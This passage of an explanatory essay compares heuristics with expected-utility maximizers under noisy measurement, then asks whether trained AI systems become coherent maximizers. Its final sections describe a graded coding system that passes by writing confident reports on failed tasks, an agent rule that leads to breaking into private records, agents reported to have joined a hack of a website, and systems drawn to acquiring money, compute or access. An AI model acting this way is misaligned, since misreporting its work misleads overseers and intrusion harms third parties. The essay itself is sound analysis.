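Lewis, who also helped develop the 2016 model, and Hao tested for reversals with 150 students choosing among gambles and 51 others choosing among disaster-rescue plans. The plans used the same numbers, with lives saved in place of dollars. Each student saw the same two main options twice, first with a decoy worse than one of them and then with a decoy worse than the other. Most choices stayed the same. When the decoys were worse on just one attribute, 66% of switches between the main gambles and 84% of switches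 between the main rescue plans went in the direction the decoys favoured. With control decoys that were worse than both main options, the figures were 45% and 33%.

In a later experiment, 456 people faced more varied dilemmas, such as which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail. Excluding one dilemma in which many people chose the decoy, choices switched in the direction the decoys favoured in about 10% of pairs and in the other direction in about 5%. The effect was strong in some dilemmas and weak in others, partly because people disagreed about which option was inferior.

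Students who reversed more often also chose gambles with a higher average expected value. Hao and Lewis take this as evidence that reversals can be part of a good strategy, although they found no such relationship for the rescue plans and hadn't planned the analysis in advance. But the relationship could appear even if reversing brought no benefit. The two main gambles were always worth about the same, so a student could do noticeably worse only by choosing decoys, and a pair that included a decoy choice could not count as a reversal. Careless students would therefore have had both lower scores and fewer reversals.

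### A rewarding policy with inconsistent choices

Selective integration and the model by Howes and colleagues both describe explicit maximizers, which score each option and choose the highest. But no fixed utility function fits their choices, because an option's score depends on what else is available. In the Howes model, scores change because the agent treats the decoy as evidence, and its choice is the best one given everything it has observed. In selective integration, the agent learns nothing new about A when it compares A with C instead of B. It distorts the scores because, over many noisy choices, the distortion prevents more mistakes than it causes.

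A policy can therefore earn the highest average reward available to a noisy agent and still produce choices that look incoherent when we compare them pair by pair. The average depends on which choices the agent faces, and Tsetsos and colleagues note that circular choices appear only when options have an unusual structure, like the three holidays. An agent loses nothing by choosing any one of several equally good holidays, but a trader who offered them in the right order could charge her for each swap, because each looks like a gain of 7.5 points. Participants didn't trade anything, so the experiments show circular choices but not a money pump. An agent who expected such traders could keep weighting selectively and refuse to buy back anything she had paid to give up.

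The word "optimal" in the paper's title also needs qualifying, because the simulations found the best w within selective integration but did not show that every consistent rule does worse. Suppose the agent knows roughly the range the values will fall in, so she subtracts 75 from each one, triples the result and weights everything equally. She no longer adjusts an option's score according to its rival, so her choices are transitive apart from random errors. With the same late noise as before, she is right about 86% of the time, compared with 84% for halving the loser. The numbers she adds are also smaller on average, so this doesn't require stronger signals.

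*Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* likewise models people as transforming each value separately before averaging. With only early noise, the model could not explain how people judged the average tilt of striped patterns. Late noise can therefore favour distorting the values without favouring circular preferences.

### Could the agent amplify everything?

Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying both inputs by a large enough factor could cancel out late noise and do better than selective integration. In the simulated choice, multiplying both by about 3.4 gives the same average lead as halving the loser, but the agent is right 87% of the time instead of 84%. The researchers think brains can't amplify without limit, because neurons have limited capacity and use energy. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, similarly argues that inconsistent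 human choices reflect a good trade-off between representing values precisely and limiting the biological resources this takes.

Many artificial systems can protect their choices from late noise without underweighting the loser. A program that adds up scores on an ordinary digital processor makes only tiny rounding errors, and its designer can usually reduce them by storing more digits. A language model that picks its next word at random, with probabilities based on scores, has a lot of noise at the last step. But its operator can make the top-scoring word as likely as she wants by lowering the "temperature" setting, which multiplies all the scores by the same number before the draw.

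Selective weighting makes more sense for hardware with limits like those of neurons. An analogue chip that adds up voltages has noise in its totals, and it can't amplify its inputs beyond the maximum voltage. Amplification also doesn't help if the noise grows in proportion to the signal, as it does when a network is trained with dropout. Dropout switches off some of the network's units at random, so larger signals produce larger random losses. Even in these cases, a designer who knows the usual range of inputs could subtract a common baseline first, as in the consistent rule above.

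Selective weighting and amplification can't counter every kind of noise. Sanborn and colleagues distinguish noise added to a person's final estimates, which matters most when the estimates are close, from general lapses, in which the person gives an unintended response. A larger gap between the estimates helps against the first kind. But if an agent presses the wrong button 5% of the time however clear the answer is, neither method will make it press the right one more often.

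## Can a maximizer that allows for its own errors always match a heuristic?

In several of the comparisons so far, a heuristic beat a plug-in maximizer but not a calibrated one. The general reason is that no rule using the same information does better on average than choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate, provided the decision maker has the correct prior and the correct model of her errors, and can compute without time or effort.

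The proof takes only a few lines. Let x stand for everything she observes, including all the noisy estimates. A rule d, whether or not it is a heuristic, names an option d(x) for each possible x. The average true value of the options it picks is

average value of d = Σ P(x) × E[μ_d(x) | x]

where the sum runs over everything she might observe, P(x) is the probability of observing x, and E[μᵢ | x] is the expected true value of option i given x. For each x, the calibrated maximizer picks the option for which E[μᵢ | x] is highest. Each term in her sum is therefore at least as large as the same term for d, and so is her total. A heuristic that ignores part of x is still a rule of this kind, so it can tie with her but can't beat her.

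The guarantee covers averages, not single decisions. A heuristic can still do better on a particular day, when the evidence happens to mislead her.

### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of such an agent's decision. Neth illustrates this in *Rational Aversion to Information* with a race between two horses, A and B, that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse gains $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, so each bet loses $0.50 on average and the agent shouldn't bet. But suppose she can first hear an accurate weather forecast. A has a 75% chance of winning in rain, and B has a 75% chance in sunshine. If she uses the forecast to bet on the likelier winner, she gains $0.25 on average.

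*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, gives a short version of the proof. Without the forecast, the agent averages each option's value over rain and sunshine and chooses the option with the highest average, which here is zero. With the forecast, she chooses the best option for each kind of weather, so her expected gain is the average of the two highest values. This is never less than the highest average she could get without the forecast, and it is greater unless one option is best whatever she learns.

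Good applied the result to evidence the agent already has. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good treated looking something up in one's own records as another observation. If looking takes no time, effort or money, an agent who meets Good's conditions can't gain by ignoring cues she already has.

There are exceptions even when information is free. Schwarz mentions a crime novel that is less fun once you know who the villain is. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game in which a player earns 2 if neither side knows the true situation, but at most 1.5 if she alone knows it, because her opponent, knowing that she knows, plays differently. These cases do little to support heuristics, because the harm doesn't come from noise.

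Neth's own exception is closer to the late noise of the previous section. Good assumed that the agent is certain she will update her beliefs correctly. Suppose instead that she sometimes misinterprets the forecast and confidently bets on the wrong horse, which costs her $1.25 on average. If the chance of this is above one in six, she should refuse to hear the forecast. A rule that keeps her from looking at a cue can therefore help if she can't trust herself to use the cue properly.

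### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), applied this kind of reasoning to the contests that take-the-best and tallying had won. They started from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Each row of X compares two objects, with +1 for a cue that favours the first, −1 for one that favours the second and 0 for a tie. y records which object was larger. The first term is the squared error on the known cases, and the second penalizes large weights. The result is the same as Bayesian inference with a bell-curve prior on each weight, centred on zero with spread η, where θ = σ²/η² and σ is the spread of the noise. A smaller η means a stronger prior.

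The derivation of tallying assumes that the decision maker knows which answer to each cue is favourable, so the prior allows only weights with the right sign. As η shrinks, the data count for less and each weight approaches its prior average, which is about 0.8η. The weights all approach zero, but their ratios approach one. Only relative weights matter when comparing two objects, so in the limit the model counts the cues in favour of each.

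Take-the-best required a different prior because it ranks the cues by validity but ignores how they overlap. Parpart and colleagues gave the model one copy of the outcome for each cue and penalized only the weights that link a copy to the other cues. With no penalty, this is ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong penalty, each cue's weight is proportional to 2v − 1, where v is the cue's own validity, so validities of 0.90 and 0.75 give weights in the ratio of 0.8 to 0.5. If the model then follows whichever cue produces the largest output, it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

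A continuous range of models lies between regression and each heuristic. These models use all the data but give it less weight than regression does. The researchers tested them on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test cases. They trained the model that leads to tallying on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons, and a prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every data set at every training size. The model that leads to take-the-best also did best with an intermediate prior in all 20 data sets.

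Regression beat tallying when both were given the signs of the cues. When the models had to estimate the signs from the data, the usual advantage of simple rules returned. This suggests that much of tallying's advantage over regression comes from avoiding wrong signs rather than from ignoring how much each cue matters.

These results undermine the claim that discarding information is the best policy, at least for these data sets. But the researchers tried 21 strengths of the tallying prior and used the test results to identify the best one, while a decision maker has to choose a strength beforehand. The results show that a better model lies between the extremes, but they don't show whether a decision maker would find it.

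A follow-up, *Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2022), makes that choice less risky by shrinking the weights toward a heuristic instead of toward zero. In the earlier comparison of two towns, regression chose A and tallying chose B. If we shrink the regression weights (5, 2 and 1) toward their average of 2.67, the choice remains A until the weights have moved about 43% of the way, then switches to B. On the same 20 data sets, ordinary ridge regression did worse when the penalty was very strong. The versions based on heuristics performed well at every strength, because a very strong penalty only turned them into the heuristic.

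### When the correct prior is missing

The dominance proof averages over the correct prior, so it doesn't apply to a maximizer who has the wrong one. She may do worse than if she had made no correction, as in the earlier two-option example.

Heuristics have the same weakness. *Cognitive success*, a paper on how to justify systems of reasoning, points out that no method of predicting from experience is reliable everywhere, or even the best available everywhere. Tallying does well where the cues matter about equally, and someone who uses it is assuming that they do. Data can correct a moderately strong prior, whereas tallying will weight the cues equally however much evidence accumulates against doing so. Data may not correct a wrong error model, though, as in the example of the drug and the straight line.

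Supporters of ecological rationality make the more basic objection that many real decisions have no correct prior. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* criticizes Parpart and colleagues for testing only basic heuristics on simple problems and for assuming too much knowledge of the possible states and outcomes. According to this objection, when a decision maker can't list what might happen, the optimal choice is not well defined and probabilities may mean little. For instance, someone choosing a career can't assign sensible probabilities to occupations that don't exist yet.

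This is a good objection to applying the proof everywhere. But it doesn't apply to the original less-is-more results, because they came from the same 20 data sets, where the researchers knew all the objects, cues and outcomes. It also doesn't show that heuristics do better when possibilities are unknown. Without a correct prior, the proof doesn't establish whether the heuristic or the maximizer will do better, so we have to test them.

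A decision maker might respond by using a range of probabilities instead of a single prior, but she then loses Good's guarantee. Wheeler gives a football version of an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, in which she puts Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup anywhere between 10% and 90%. She holds a bet that pays her €1 if a fair coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany loses. Otherwise she pays €1. She can get out of the bet for 50 cents.

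Before the toss, the bet has a 50% chance of winning whatever Germany's chances are, so it is worth zero and she keeps it. Once she sees heads, she wins only if Germany does, and the chance of that could be as low as 10%. If she judges options by their worst case, the bet is now worth −€0.80, so she pays 50 cents to get out of it. She would do the same after tails. She would therefore rather not see the coin, although looking is free. Some philosophers see such cases as a reason to reject ranges of probabilities, but Wheeler instead doubts that free information is always welcome.

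### When thinking takes time

The proof also assumes that computation costs nothing. Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used, illustrated the problem with this in a passage that Wheeler quotes. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π is required by the theory to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize is worth.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian discuss a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A designer could let the program decide which calculations are worth making, but that decision also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

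They propose to look for the best program instead of the best action. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better, on average, in the same environment. The designer therefore maximizes

average value of program l, when machine M runs it in environment E

over all the programs that M can run. This standard is always attainable in principle, because it compares a program only with others that could actually run.

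Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with an automated mail sorter. In a simplified version, one letter arrives each second. A careful program reads addresses with 99% accuracy but needs two seconds per letter, while a quick rule takes one second and is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 letters, the careful program has time for only 50, so it sorts about 50 correctly, while the quick rule sorts 90 correctly. If letters arrived every two seconds, or the machine were twice as fast, the careful program would sort 99 correctly and the quick rule would still sort 90. Which program is better therefore depends on the machine and how fast the mail arrives.

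A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to maximize anything when it runs. The designer does the maximizing, and the resulting program may be a simple rule. Such a rule doesn't contradict the dominance proof, because the machine can't run the proof's calibrated maximizer in time.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to the human mind. For a single decision, the best heuristic is the one that maximizes

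expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

Suppose a right answer is worth £1. A heuristic finds the right answer 71% of the time and takes one second, while a fuller analysis finds it 74% of the time and takes ten. The analysis is worth 3p more on average but takes nine seconds longer, so it is better only if the person values her time at less than £12 an hour.

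Satisficing can be the best strategy under this standard. Lieder and Griffiths describe someone who wants to win at least $5 and is choosing among seven gambles. She takes the second one without looking at the rest, because all its payoffs are above $5. They cite work by Caplin and colleagues showing that satisficing is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information takes time or effort.

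How closely people meet the standard is still uncertain. In experiments on quick perceptual judgements, they gather more information than is optimal for balancing speed and accuracy. Researchers using resource-rational analysis can also revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes when a prediction fails, so a good fit is stronger evidence if they have measured that time and effort independently. Lieder and Griffiths present the approach as a method for building theories rather than a finished theory of how people think.

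### Who chooses the heuristic?

The computer scientist Sanmay Das supports bounded optimality as a goal, but he points out that the best program depends on which problems the agent should expect to face, and there is no obvious way to decide that. He adds that even with a list of problems, the best program is usually too hard to compute.

Lieder and Griffiths argue that people rarely face this task because evolution, learning and childhood development have already given them workable rules. But a separate rule for every situation would take too many resources, partly because people would have to choose among the rules. They conclude that even a resource-rational mind may need heuristics for choosing heuristics.

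Choosing a rule by noisy comparisons brings back the optimizer's curse. Suppose a manager tests ten rules, each on a different set of 50 past decisions. If every rule is right 70% of the time, the best record will average about 80%. If one rule is right 75% of the time and the other nine 70%, the better rule will have the best record only about a quarter of the time.

The problem is often easier to manage for rules than for single options, though. A manager who uses a rule repeatedly can keep collecting evidence about it. With 1,000 decisions per rule, she would identify the best rule about 96% of the time. Until then, choosing the wrong rule lowers her accuracy by only five percentage points. She can also shrink the records toward their average, as a calibrated maximizer would. None of this helps much with a one-time decision unlike any in her records.

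Clifton and DiGiovanni, AI safety researchers who think about how to influence the long-term future, are concerned with this kind of decision. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they question whether "good performance" can justify a heuristic. One such justification is that an agent who keeps using whatever has worked best will eventually do about as well as possible. This requires many attempts with visible results, but nobody can repeatedly try ways of preventing an irreversible catastrophe to see which work.

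Another defense of a heuristic appeals to its past record. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that a record is useful only if whatever made the heuristic succeed before is also present in the new case. Trusting one's gut may be a good way to judge people but a bad way to pick stocks. The belief that the cases are alike needs its own justification, and if that is another track record, the same question arises again. They think the justification has to end in principles that people accept for other reasons, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

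Their challenge is much weaker for take-the-best on house prices, where a test on new houses is good evidence about similar houses. It is strong for decisions whose results nobody will observe, but it applies equally there to a calibrated maximizer, who also can't get her prior from a track record. She also can't defend her method just because it avoids guaranteed losses. Clifton and DiGiovanni note that such arguments require only that her choices fit some prior and utility function, and that an agent can meet this requirement with a procedure that uses no single prior.

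## Does noise keep trained systems from becoming coherent maximizers?

Arguments about guaranteed losses also support a well-known prediction that highly capable AI systems will act as if they maximized expected utility, because a system that didn't would waste resources or let others take advantage of it. Noise seems to be a reason to doubt this prediction. If simple rules beat explicit maximization when measurements are poor, training on poor measurements might produce collections of simple rules with no single goal behind them.

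### The coherence argument

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out the basis for the prediction in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of his examples is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one life but refuses to spend $10,000 on hygiene training that would save a hundred, he could save more lives for less money. If his spending wastes nothing, so that moving money around couldn't save more lives, his choices must fit some consistent price for a life, at least when each option is small compared with the budget. He may never think about such a price, and may find the idea offensive, so this is as-if maximization.

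Circular preferences are wasteful too, since a trader can charge for each swap around the circle. Yudkowsky argues that a large family of theorems extends this point to uncertain outcomes. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But he suggests people might be unable to spot the remaining inconsistencies in a much more capable system, so it would still look coherent to them.

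The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises:

- An agent that violates any of the conditions for expected-utility maximization is open to a guaranteed loss.
- Advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses.
- Knowing that a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

He rejects all three, although he thinks weaker versions of the argument may survive.

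### What do the theorems prove?

Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, objects that the theorems don't establish what people cite them for. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't involve losses. Anyone using it to predict how AI systems will behave has to show separately that violating each of its conditions leads to a loss, which requires further assumptions about how the agent acts.

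Thornley focuses on the condition that an agent can rank any two options. Suppose a booking agent has no preference between a direct flight and a cheaper one with a stop, and still has none if the direct flight costs £1 more. It might swap a direct ticket for the one with a stop, then swap back at the higher price and end up £1 worse off. It could avoid this loss by never accepting anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Yet no utility function fits its preferences, because if the two flights had equal utility, adding £1 to the direct fare would make the agent prefer the flight with a stop.

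Bales suspects that the argument for this condition does work if we only want to model how a system behaves. He finds a gap in the argument for the condition that excludes infinitely bad outcomes. An agent that violates that condition might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some catastrophe, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller risk. That may be strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a little more safety for its penny.

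### How much does as-if maximization predict?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raises a different problem, which is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground maximizes the function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Grace (2021) reconstructs this argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before replying to it.

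Bales shows that even an apparent money pump fits this pattern. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Perhaps the agent most wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

We might try to exclude such utility functions by requiring that utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. Richard Ngo, who agrees with Shah, points out that this also excludes reasonable goals. Someone who wants to win an election without cheating cares how she won, and the final state of the world may contain no trace of that. But if utility can depend on the whole history, no sequence of actions is incoherent.

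This objection weakens the argument from noise as much as the coherence argument, because if every behaviour fits some utility function, noise can't make a system incoherent. Both sides therefore need to restrict which utility functions count. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), the blogger DragonGod defines a strongly coherent system as one whose decisions approximately maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Noise might prevent this kind of coherence, or a slightly looser kind in which the utility function can also take into account recognizable facts about how an outcome came about.

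### Grace's rejoinder

Grace agrees that coherence doesn't logically exclude any behaviour, but argues that it can make some behaviour more likely. She also distinguishes between behaviour that an observer can explain away and preferences that really are consistent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple have a reason to change what they are doing.

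In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant actually cares about gym access and money but weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to correct itself, even though an observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence.

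Grace sees three ways such pressure could operate. The system could reform its own preferences, its makers could correct or select it, or more coherent competitors could displace it. She expects reform to leave a system's preferences close to where they started but with less conflict among them. For instance, a system that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue balls and sometimes for fifteen might settle on twelve, but it would be unlikely to come to prefer one peculiar sequence of trades. She therefore thinks reform would usually make a system pursue its goals more effectively.

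She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and it may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

### The argument from noise

The case for expecting noise to prevent coherence can be reconstructed as follows:

1. When measurements are noisy, heuristics outperform explicit maximizers.
2. Training selects systems for performance.
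3. So training under noise favours systems built out of heuristics.
4. Systems built out of heuristics are not coherent maximizers.
5. So noise makes trained systems less likely to become coherent maximizers.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes what such a system might look like. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that reinforcement creates and that become active in particular contexts. When a person sees a friend smile, for example, her brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. *shard theory is it true for humans* says the theory might also apply to AI, because developers often train AI systems by reinforcement.

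DragonGod extends the idea to other kinds of training. On this view, an intelligent system carries out whatever computations correlated with past success. One piece of evidence is that mammals seem to value friendship, play and safety for their own sake, although evolution selected only for survival and reproduction. DragonGod calls these ideas low-confidence speculation.

Shard theory doesn't depend on noise, since reinforcement could leave such influences behind even if every reward were exact. Some of its supporters connect it to noise through the optimizer's curse. An agent that considers only a few plans, suggested by what has worked before, will come across fewer that it overrates than an agent that searches all possible plans. How much this protects the agent depends on how it comes up with those few plans.

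### Would training choose the heuristic?

The evidence that heuristics outperform explicit maximizers comes mostly from comparisons with plug-in maximizers that had little data. A calibrated maximizer with the right prior would at least match the heuristics. Human decision makers often have no good way to find that prior, but a system can learn one in training, because the training cases are a sample of what it should expect.

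In the earlier choice between two options, where option 1 is better by 1 on average, the decision makers differ only in how low the measurement must fall before they switch to option 2. With an error spread of 1, the plug-in maximizer's cutoff is 0, the calibrated maximizer's is −1, and someone who always takes option 1 has no cutoff.

Suppose training adjusts the cutoff to whatever earns the most. With 400 past decisions whose true outcomes are known, a cutoff of −1 would earn more than both the others about 98% of the time. Training would then produce the calibrated maximizer's choices without anyone writing down a prior. The trained system might not compute an expected value either, since it could make the same choices by comparing a number with −1.

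With an error spread of 3, a network would gain so little from the measurement that it might well learn to ignore it. Noise would then have favoured a heuristic, as the argument predicts. But the calibrated maximizer also takes option 1 almost always at that level of noise, so the network's behaviour would be no less coherent.

Noise could make behaviour less coherent if it enters late, during the system's computation, as it does in the experiments on circular choices. But those experiments were on people, and digital systems can protect a calculation from noise more easily.

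### Can a collection of rules be coherent?

A system built out of heuristics can still be a coherent maximizer, because coherence depends on how a system behaves, not how it works. Imagine a travel assistant with two separate rules: it pays up to £30 to save an hour on a flight, but only up to £10 to save an hour by taking a taxi. One week it pays £28 for a flight that is an hour faster and refuses a £12 taxi that would also have saved an hour. Taking the taxi and the slower flight would have saved the same amount of time for £16 less, so the assistant is wasteful in the same way as the hospital administrator.

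Now suppose its training score counts an hour as worth £20. Training would push each limit toward £20, even if the two rules were unconnected and training adjusted them separately. The assistant would then trade money for time at a consistent rate without calculating the rate or comparing all its options. A single training score can therefore make a collection of rules coherent, at least in the situations that training covers.

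Noise can also make a coherent system look inconsistent. Suppose the assistant's map predicts accurately how much time a flight will save, but taxis save on average only half the time it predicts. The assistant should then pay at most £10 per predicted hour saved by taxi and £20 per predicted hour saved by flight. These limits value real time equally because they correct for the map's error, but someone who saw only the predictions would think the assistant valued time differently in the two cases.

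Shard theory doesn't rule out this kind of coherence. In *shard theory is it true for humans*, a baby who likes juice learns to grab the pouch, to move around looking for it and to model where it might be. Modeling the pouch's location is a step toward planning, so a learned influence can use a model of the world instead of being a simple reflex.

A commenter on DragonGod's post argues that an agent's shards will tend to stop interfering with each other, at least in matters the agent cares about strongly. The commenter doesn't expect the agent to become a maximizer in every context, because that would mean changing itself in ways its present values oppose. DragonGod quotes Turner's comparison of utility to a measuring stick, which helps someone who cares about both dogs and diamonds avoid wasting resources that could have brought her more of either. She can do this without adopting one utility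 function for her whole life.

### When the environment changes

A rule can match a calibrated maximizer in training and fail badly elsewhere. Suppose that, in the two-option example with an error spread of 1, option 1 becomes worse than option 2 by 1 on average. Compared with always taking option 2, always taking option 1 now loses 1.00 per decision, and using the trained cutoff of −1 loses 0.22. A system that learned the new average and recalculated its cutoff would gain 0.03. A system that has to work in many environments therefore benefits from being able to revise its rules, although its way of revising them could also be a learned habit, such as raising the cutoff after each loss.

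Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the cooling and makes the room colder. The thermostat seemed to pursue a temperature, but it did so only while its surroundings stayed the same.

Levine then explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep succeeding after such changes. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments while experimenters vary the share of patients who have a hidden condition. If it always chooses well, the share at which it switches treatments reveals how effective it believes they are. An observer who knows the agent's utility function can repeat this for many changes to recover an approximate model of what causes what. The model is more accurate when the agent's choices are closer to the best possible.

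Later work by Richens, Everitt and David Abel covers agents that can reach many different goals in several steps. For these agents, the upper limit on the recovered model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in a goal, so it halves when goals become four times as long.

The theorem makes it hard to argue that a robust system could do without a model, since its behaviour must contain the same information as one. But Levine notes that it doesn't show whether or how the agent represents that model internally, which has to be tested with experiments on trained networks. The theorem also doesn't show that robust agents acquire coherent goals, because it assumes a utility function from the start.

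Planning with a model helps in a new environment if the model is still accurate there and the old responses no longer work. A delivery robot that knows the layout of a building can find another route when someone locks a door, while a memorized series of turns would take it into the door. But if its map is wrong, planning further ahead can make things worse.

### Do the pressures toward coherence grow with capability?

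More data quickly weakens the case for heuristics. In the two-option example, averaging 12 measurements that each have an error spread of 3 reduces the spread to 0.87, and even the plug-in maximizer then matches the fixed rule. Unlimited further measurement would add only about 0.05 per decision to the calibrated maximizer's earnings. More data also makes a system better informed without necessarily making its aims more consistent, because training corrects an inconsistency only if the inconsistency measurably lowers the score.

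Small inconsistencies usually do little harm. Suppose the travel assistant gets offers to save an hour at prices spread evenly between £0 and £40, and an hour is worth £20. With a limit of £30, it overpays on a quarter of all offers and loses an average of £1.25 per offer. With a limit of £21, it loses only 1.25p per offer, so an error one tenth as large costs one hundredth as much. If removing the error took 1p of computing per offer, it would not be worth doing once the limit was below about £20.90. If computing were 100 times cheaper, that threshold would fall to about £20.09. Cheaper computing therefore moves the system closer to coherence, but removing the last of the error would still cost more than it saved.

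Better models make planning more useful, but planning for everything is impossible. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states, and one described by 40 has about a trillion. Bales notes that exact expected-utility maximization becomes intractable when the description is detailed enough, and that a coarser description makes it feasible by leaving out some of the detail. Levine describes a design from neuroscience that requires less computation, in which an agent restricts its beliefs to a simple family and directly values the information it expects to gain at the next step. Neither approach makes an agent exactly coherent in every situation, although both could come close in the situations that matter most.

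Competitors could make small inconsistencies much more expensive. Suppose the assistant buys a time-saving upgrade for £20.90 under one rule and sells the same upgrade for £20 under another. Random offers would cost it about 1p each, but a trader who discovered both rules could make 90p each time they sold it the upgrade and bought it back. Levine suggests that competition may, over time, select agents that are well described as maximizing something.

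Bales gives several reasons to expect this pressure to have less effect. An exploiter has to know about the inconsistency, want to use it and have access to the right goods. Someone who wants to take advantage of an AI system can also deceive or threaten it, and coherent preferences don't protect against that. Developers might do more good by teaching the system to recognize fraud than by making its preferences consistent. The assistant could also stop the losses by refusing that one pair of trades, without making the rest of its preferences consistent.

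Real institutions survive with this weakness. Bales describes a company board on which Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Majority voting then produces a cycle. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other benefits. The comparison is loose, since a board can discuss before voting, but it shows that competition doesn't remove every inconsistency.

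A system that can revise itself might be able to find and remove its own inconsistencies with little effort, but it is less clear that it would choose to. Bales considers a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. If it gives the successor a consistent ranking with A above C, the successor may pay to exchange C for A. The original system would regard that payment as worse than useless, because it prefers C. It would benefit from a successor that nobody could exploit, but that successor would sometimes act against the original system's current preferences.

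A commenter on DragonGod's post argues that even systems that don't want to become maximizers might build them, just as humans, who aren't coherent maximizers, are now building AI. DragonGod replies that people only know how to produce sophisticated intelligence through search-like processes such as training, and that these don't produce utility maximizers. The commenter answers that this limit may not last, because a more capable system could put an existing mind inside a loop that evaluates plans. Self-revision and designing successors seem the most likely routes to near-full coherence, since they don't depend on training to penalize each small inconsistency. They still require a system that wants a coherent maximizer and knows how to build one.

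Greater capability could also work against coherence, because a system that distinguishes more outcomes has more preferences to keep consistent. With 10 outcomes there are 45 pairs to compare, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Bales suggests that this may partly explain why humans violate the conditions of expected-utility theory in ways that many other animals don't. He doesn't consider the evidence decisive, and direct measurements of language models are a better test of whether this happens in AI.

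He concludes that avoiding exploitation will probably push AI systems toward approximate coherence, especially in situations that are common or carry a serious risk of exploitation. The same conclusion fits the other pressures, because each gives a system a reason to remove the inconsistencies that cause its largest losses, and all except deliberate redesign weaken as the remaining losses shrink.

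### Training is also selection on a noisy score

Training selects policies that score well, which may not be the ones that perform well if the score is wrong. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to the choice among policies, even if none of them maximizes anything when it runs.

Suppose developers compare two programming systems. The first solves 80% of its tasks and admits when it has failed. The second solves only 70%, but it writes confident reports, and the grader wrongly passes half of its failures, so it scores 85% on average. If the developers grade each system on 100 separate tasks, the worse system wins about 82% of the time. If they use 1,000 tasks each, it wins more than 99% of the time. Random noise in the smaller test sometimes offsets the grader's systematic error, so collecting more data makes the developers more likely to choose the worse system.

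The winning system may follow a simple rule, such as "Write a confident report," without searching for ways to deceive the grader. Training can strengthen such a rule merely because it raises the score. A system that explicitly plans how to please the grader might produce the same reports, so developers can't tell from the score alone which kind of system they have. The difference matters when the task or the grader changes, because the system that plans could look for new errors to exploit, while the rule might stop working.

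Levine warns against assuming that a system trained to maximize a reward will adopt that reward as its goal, and cites experiments in which systems pursued something else in a new environment. Training on a noisy score could therefore produce a system with a coherent but unintended goal, or one with only a set of habits that happened to earn reward.

### Would a system without an explicit maximum be safe?

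A system can do a lot of harm without calculating the best way to do it. Levine imagines a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so it puts the pizza down in traffic. The drone has a harmless goal and may be following simple instructions. A software agent with the rule "if access is denied, try another account" could likewise break into private records without comparing the value of a break-in with the alternatives.

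Goals can also be harmful without being fixed or deeply held. Levine writes that during the July 2026 hack of the website Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents adopted another agent's goal of breaking into the site. The incident doesn't show how those agents made decisions. But the chance that they would pursue a different goal the next day would have been little help to anyone whose site was under attack.

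Inconsistency gives some protection when a system's rules interfere with one another. Grace compares such a system to two drivers who take turns at the wheel but want to go to different places. They won't get as far in any direction as one driver would, but they can still hit someone. A system that is inconsistent about most things may also be very consistent about getting money, computing power or access, because these help it follow many of its rules.

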